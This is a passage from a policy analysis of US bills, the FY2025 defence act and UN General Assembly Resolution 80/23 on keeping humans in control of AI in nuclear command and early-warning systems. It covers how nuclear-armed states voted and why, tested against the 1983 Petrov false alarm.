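A law would be harder for a new president to discard. In April 2023 Senator Edward Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred the use of federal funds to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for such a launch, with an autonomous weapons system that was not under "meaningful human control". That Congress did not pass it.

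The sponsors said the bill would write the posture review's policy into law, but it covered only the "executing" half of that policy. A program that judges warnings characterizes an enemy's attack and does not choose targets or launch anything, so the bill would have allowed one to replace Petrov. Like Heatherly's proposed law, the bill kept the final decision under human control but did not cover the advice behind it.

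In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress stated a policy that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. The provision names the functioning of the weapons, the validation of communications from those in command, and the principle that humans must take positive action to carry out the president's decisions. All of these concern the weapons or the order to use them. An advocate could argue that a human check on warnings is also a nuclear safeguard, but Congress did not list it. A statement of policy is also weaker than a ban on spending, because officials can disagree about whether a given system compromises a safeguard.

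### What the General Assembly demanded

Resolution 80/23 covers a wider range of systems than any of these American texts. Mexico led the work, and the United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as Mexico's partners on the draft. The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025, but it is not legally binding.

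In the preamble, the Assembly first reaffirms that eliminating nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use, and that reducing risk is no substitute. It then raises two concerns about AI. The first is that AI-driven decision-making could weaken human oversight, distort the conditions in which people decide, and leave them less time, particularly at critical stages "such as decision to launch". The second is that malfunctions, intrusions and biases could produce false or misleading outputs and so lead to accidental use. This second concern describes the kind of failure that happened in 1983, although Oko's program was not AI in the modern sense. The preamble then quotes the existing promises and ends with possible benefits of AI, but only for disarmament, such as better verification.

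Four operative paragraphs follow:

1. The Assembly demands that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI.
2. It urges nuclear-weapon states that have not done so to publish policies to the same effect. These should also affirm that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and explain how this works in practice.
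3. It calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures on human control.
4. It puts the subject on the provisional agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026.

Early-warning systems are part of NC3, so paragraph 1 covers all three steps, as well as detection. But it requires control over the systems, not human involvement in each judgment they make. A government could plausibly claim to have kept control and oversight if the General Staff could overrule the machine in Petrov's place, inspect its work and switch it off, but not if nobody supervised the machine. The French and British formula covers fewer actions but sets a stricter requirement for each.

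The scope of paragraph 2 depends largely on what "initiate" means. On the more natural reading, initiating a decision means making it, and the paragraph rules out a machine that launches by itself but permits one that only assesses warnings. If initiating instead means starting the process by which leaders decide, an automatic alert that summoned them to a conference would come close to violating the paragraph. Even then, a machine would be acceptable in Petrov's place as long as a human duty officer at the General Staff chose whether to call the leaders.

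| Text | Warning assessment | Attack characterization | Launch decision | Would a machine in Petrov's place break it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British AI strategy, June 2022 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | No |
| American, British and French paper, July 2022 | Covered if "critical" | Covered if "critical" | Covered | Probably |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Covered if "critical" | Covered if "critical" | Covered | Probably |
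| Block Nuclear Launch bill, 2023 (not passed) | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | No |
| China and the United States, November 2024 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | No |
| US defence act for fiscal year 2025 | Not listed | Not listed | Covers carrying out the president's decision | Probably not |
| Resolution 80/23, paragraph 1 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Only if nobody oversees the machine |
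| Resolution 80/23, paragraph 2 (a request for national policies) | Covered by general oversight | Covered by general oversight | Covered, with a bar on autonomous initiation | Only if nobody oversees the machine |

### How the nuclear-armed states voted

The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

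France and Britain thus voted against a resolution that quotes their own promise. According to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, they and the United States objected that the text left out the potential benefits of AI for NC3. This is accurate, since the preamble mentions benefits only for disarmament. Australia also wanted more balance, as United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025) records, and Switzerland thought the text could have explained better how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, according to United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Yet both voted for the resolution, and Japan, which had a similar concern, abstained. The missing benefits are therefore a rather weak reason for voting no. France and Britain may also have wanted to avoid a demand covering every NC3 system when their own promise covers only "critical"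 actions.

The United States had a wider objection to UN work on military AI. On the same day, the Assembly passed a general resolution on AI in the military domain by 167 votes to 5. The United States and Russia voted against it, although the United States had supported a similar text in 2024. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American delegation's warning that the resolution could lead to "a global governance regime" with centralized control over the technology. This objection to the general resolution probably also helps explain the American vote on nuclear command.

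Russia gave its reasons on 30 October 2025, before the vote in the First Committee, the Assembly's committee on disarmament. Its delegate called the resolution premature and said that states, primarily those with nuclear weapons, should discuss AI and nuclear weapons as part of strategic stability as a whole. He also said that countries had no shared definition of AI or of human control, so they could interpret any commitment differently. Russia asked other delegations to vote no too.

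The point about definitions has some merit. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes more than ten years of talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, in which states still disagree about how much human control the law requires. But those talks, which include Russia, produced a consensus that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons. States reached it without first settling the definitions, so Russia could have accepted a general principle here too.

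Ten months after the Assembly's vote, Putin cited Petrov as a warning about AI. Russia had objected to the forum and the wording but had not claimed that machines should decide, so his warning does not quite contradict its position. But his example concerned a machine at Petrov's post, which the narrow sentence agreed by China and the United States does not cover. Resolution 80/23 comes much closer to addressing his worry. Russia is the only one of the five nuclear states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty with no promise of its own quoted in the resolution.

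According to RSIS, China abstained for reasons similar to those of the other nuclear powers. Pakistan thought the text left out risks outside NC3 and differences in how nuclear-armed states run their systems and disclose information about them. India has told the First Committee that human judgment and oversight are essential in military AI. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) finds little sign that India will soon automate its nuclear command, because Indian politicians guard their control of the weapons closely.

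Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) records separate votes on only two paragraphs of the text. The Assembly kept the preamble's paragraph on the technical failings of AI by 104 votes to 7, with 47 abstentions, and the paragraph that put the subject on the next agenda by 104 to 8, with 44 abstentions. The record shows that several of the nine opponents did not want the discussion to continue, but it does not show that any of them rejects the demand for human control, because there was no separate vote on it.

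Switzerland abstained on the paragraph about technical failings because its delegate thought the wording might imply that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident, a concern that bears on Petrov's case. The preamble warns that misleading outputs "in turn" could have catastrophic results, but omits what would have to go wrong in between.

### The discussion in 2026

The UN held its first meeting on military AI in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. In *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, Klare (2026) describes an informal exchange among governments and nongovernmental organizations, mostly about conventional warfare. Klare reports that some participants warned that AI in nuclear command could cause escalation, and that many insisted that humans must make decisions about using nuclear weapons. That is again the narrow version, even though the Assembly had adopted a broader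 one six months earlier.

On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons ended a conference in New York by calling for nuclear weapons to be kept under human control because of the risks of AI. No nuclear-armed state attended, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026). The parties to the treaty have already renounced nuclear weapons, so their call can put pressure on other countries but does not change how anyone runs a warning centre.

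### Why governments may prefer narrow wording

A government that promises only to keep the launch decision human gives up very little, because it can still use AI to sort sensor data and identify false alarms, which even some opponents of automated launch want. Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, compared how the United States, China and Russia discuss AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), in a comparison reproduced by the Observer Research Foundation. All three discuss using AI for early warning. American sources mention tactical warning and attack assessment, Chinese sources strategic warning, and Russian sources rapid detection of threats and prediction of damage. A promise that covered warning assessment could restrict uses of AI that all three seem to want.

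Secrecy is another reason. To show that humans take part in every action critical to informing a leader, a state would have to describe who receives which data and where software makes a judgment. An enemy could use that description to decide which program to deceive. The Assembly allowed for this by asking states to share information voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security", but that exception lets a government withhold almost anything.

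Either wording is hard to verify. An inspector might be able to confirm that a launch order needs codes that only a person can enter, though few states would allow even that inspection. To check the broader promise, the inspector would also have to know whether officers in a warning centre judge the alerts themselves or just pass on a program's conclusions. Their habits could change with a software update or a new commander. A government may reasonably hesitate to make the broader promise, because it could break it without noticing and its rivals could break it undetected.

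These are decent reasons to draft carefully, but they do not justify leaving warning assessment out altogether. States already make nuclear promises that nobody can verify, including China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. The sentence Biden and Xi agreed on is not verifiable either.

### Why critics want more

Critics such as Keating, Nazir and Imtiaz object to narrow promises because leaders depend on information from their warning systems. Some governments want to go further. Egypt voted for the resolution but regretted that the sponsors had weakened it during negotiations, and called for attention to AI in the entire life cycle of nuclear weapons. Mozambique warned that most current safeguards "predate the age of algorithmic warfare", according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor*.

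A promise that covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons also does not guard against a machine that wrongly dismisses an alert. If a program in Petrov's place mistook a real attack for sunlight on clouds and sent no alert to the higher posts, the leaders would have nothing to decide until another sensor detected the attack or warheads exploded. Humans would still formally control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" in the French and British formula covers this case, because dismissing an alert determines what a leader learns.

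Broadly worded promises have their own weakness, because they can be kept even when the human check fails. Suppose the test replaces Petrov with another officer instead of a machine, and that officer confirms the attack without further thought, as Petrov expected his colleagues would have done. A human would have been in the loop for an action critical to informing the decision, and humans would have had control and oversight of the system. Every promise in the table would have been kept, even though the officer had confirmed a false warning to his superiors.

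The texts require a human presence but do not specify what the human must be able to do. RSIS lists the definition of human control and the meaning of oversight among the open questions, and Switzerland complained that the resolution did not address what human control involves for nuclear weapons. The resolution's demand covers whole NC3 systems, but Australia, which supported it, described it as a signal about human control of "the decision to use nuclear weapons", which is only the last step. Less friendly governments could certainly read it that narrowly too.

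A government could make a more useful promise without revealing much. It could pledge that no machine's assessment of a missile attack will reach its leaders until an officer with access to the sensor readings has had the chance to reject it, and that leaders will receive any disagreement along with the assessment. Replacing Petrov with a machine would clearly break this pledge unless an officer elsewhere did that job. Software could still detect launches and recommend a conclusion, and the enemy would learn only that a trained person reviews the software's assessment before leaders see it. Outsiders could not verify the pledge, but officers in the warning centre would know what their government had promised and whether they could carry it out.
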